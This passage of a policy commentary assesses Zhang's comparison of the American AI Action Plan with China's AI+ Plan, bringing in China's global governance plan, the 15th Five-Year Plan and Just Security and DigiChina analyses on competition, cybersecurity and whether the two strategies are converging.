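Zhang counted 24 uses of "national security" in the American plan and one in the Chinese State Council's plan. The American uses mostly referred to threats from abroad, while the Chinese one appeared among measures for domestic order, including policing, disaster prevention and control of the internet. Zhang concluded that the United States is "far less afraid of its own people".

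However, the count is poor evidence of what the governments fear, because the documents had different purposes. The National Security Advisor helped lead work on the American plan, which was about beating China as well as adopting AI, while the State Council was writing a guide to adoption. Translation is also a problem because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the translators had to choose between them each time.

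The Chinese plan does not mention the military, and Zhang observes that it seems to have China competing with itself rather than with the United States. Zhang cautions that the plan shows only what the state chose to present in public, and that the Chinese armed forces almost certainly have plans for AI and the diplomats are almost certainly studying the technology race.

Zhang's comparison leaves out China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025, three days after the American plan. It has 13 recommendations on international matters, while the AI+ Plan has only two short items on them. Including it would have added detail to Zhang's brief account of China's offer to poorer countries, in which Beijing promises access to AI through the United Nations without explicitly demanding support for Chinese values. It would have added little about rivalry because, as Just Security's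 *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* notes, the global plan avoids naming the United States or any other country.

The 15th Five-Year Plan is much blunter about international competition than the AI+ Plan. Chorzempa, in the DigiChina forum, quotes its references to "fierce international competition" and finds that both countries now frame AI as crucial to strategic competition. The inward focus Zhang described therefore applies to the AI+ Plan, not to Chinese AI policy in general.

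Zhang rated the American plan "far more mature" on cybersecurity because it covered hostile attacks, sharing information about software flaws, and incident response. The Chinese plan had little beyond a general line about protecting algorithms, data and infrastructure. But China's five-year plan has a cybersecurity section, and Mei Danowski of the research firm Natto Thoughts says in the DigiChina forum that it includes security reviews for critical infrastructure and, for the first time, backup and disaster-recovery systems.

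### Are the two strategies converging?

Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* argues instead that the United States and China are becoming more alike despite their rhetoric. Both want faster adoption at home, support AI exports and open source, and try to manage risks without slowing development. To get there, the Trump administration gave safety a lower priority than Biden's had, while Beijing relaxed some of its ideological controls on technology and slowly began to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

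The convergence argument rests on a comparison of the American plan with China's global plan rather than with the AI+ Plan, so it does not answer Zhang directly. But the AI+ Plan arguably suits the argument better, because it is about domestic adoption. Zhang's own findings on open source and the low priority of safety also support the convergence argument. The other Just Security article looked at the same two July documents and found a "widening rift", so the conclusion depends largely on whether one compares the governments' language or their measures.

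Zhang sees a "dramatic" difference in how the two governments approach adoption. Beijing wanted every sector to try AI first and get results later, whereas Washington, despite its "try-first" slogan, proposed more cautious steps with measurable improvements. Chorzempa, in the DigiChina forum, sees the biggest difference in the role of the state. Washington mostly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants to organise chips, computing power and data itself. This difference seems the best way to reconcile the two readings, because governments can share goals and pursue them very differently. Zhang's account of how State Council directives move through the bureaucracy fits this explanation well.

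### Zhang's own views on AI risk

Zhang describes the AI+ Plan as close to "accelerationist", meaning that it favours developing AI as fast as possible, but does not endorse that position. Zhou, not Zhang, claims that too little development is the biggest danger. In a note at the top of the article, the writer Claire Berlinski, who shared the piece, complains that neither government grasps how dangerous AI is.

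Zhang does not say in the article whether AGI is likely or would be dangerous. Zhang's concerns are more immediate, chiefly that the Chinese state may sacrifice workers and that its plan puts too little emphasis on securing AI systems. Zhang thinks it is too early to know whether the Chinese or the American approach to adoption will work better, and that the answer may vary by sector.
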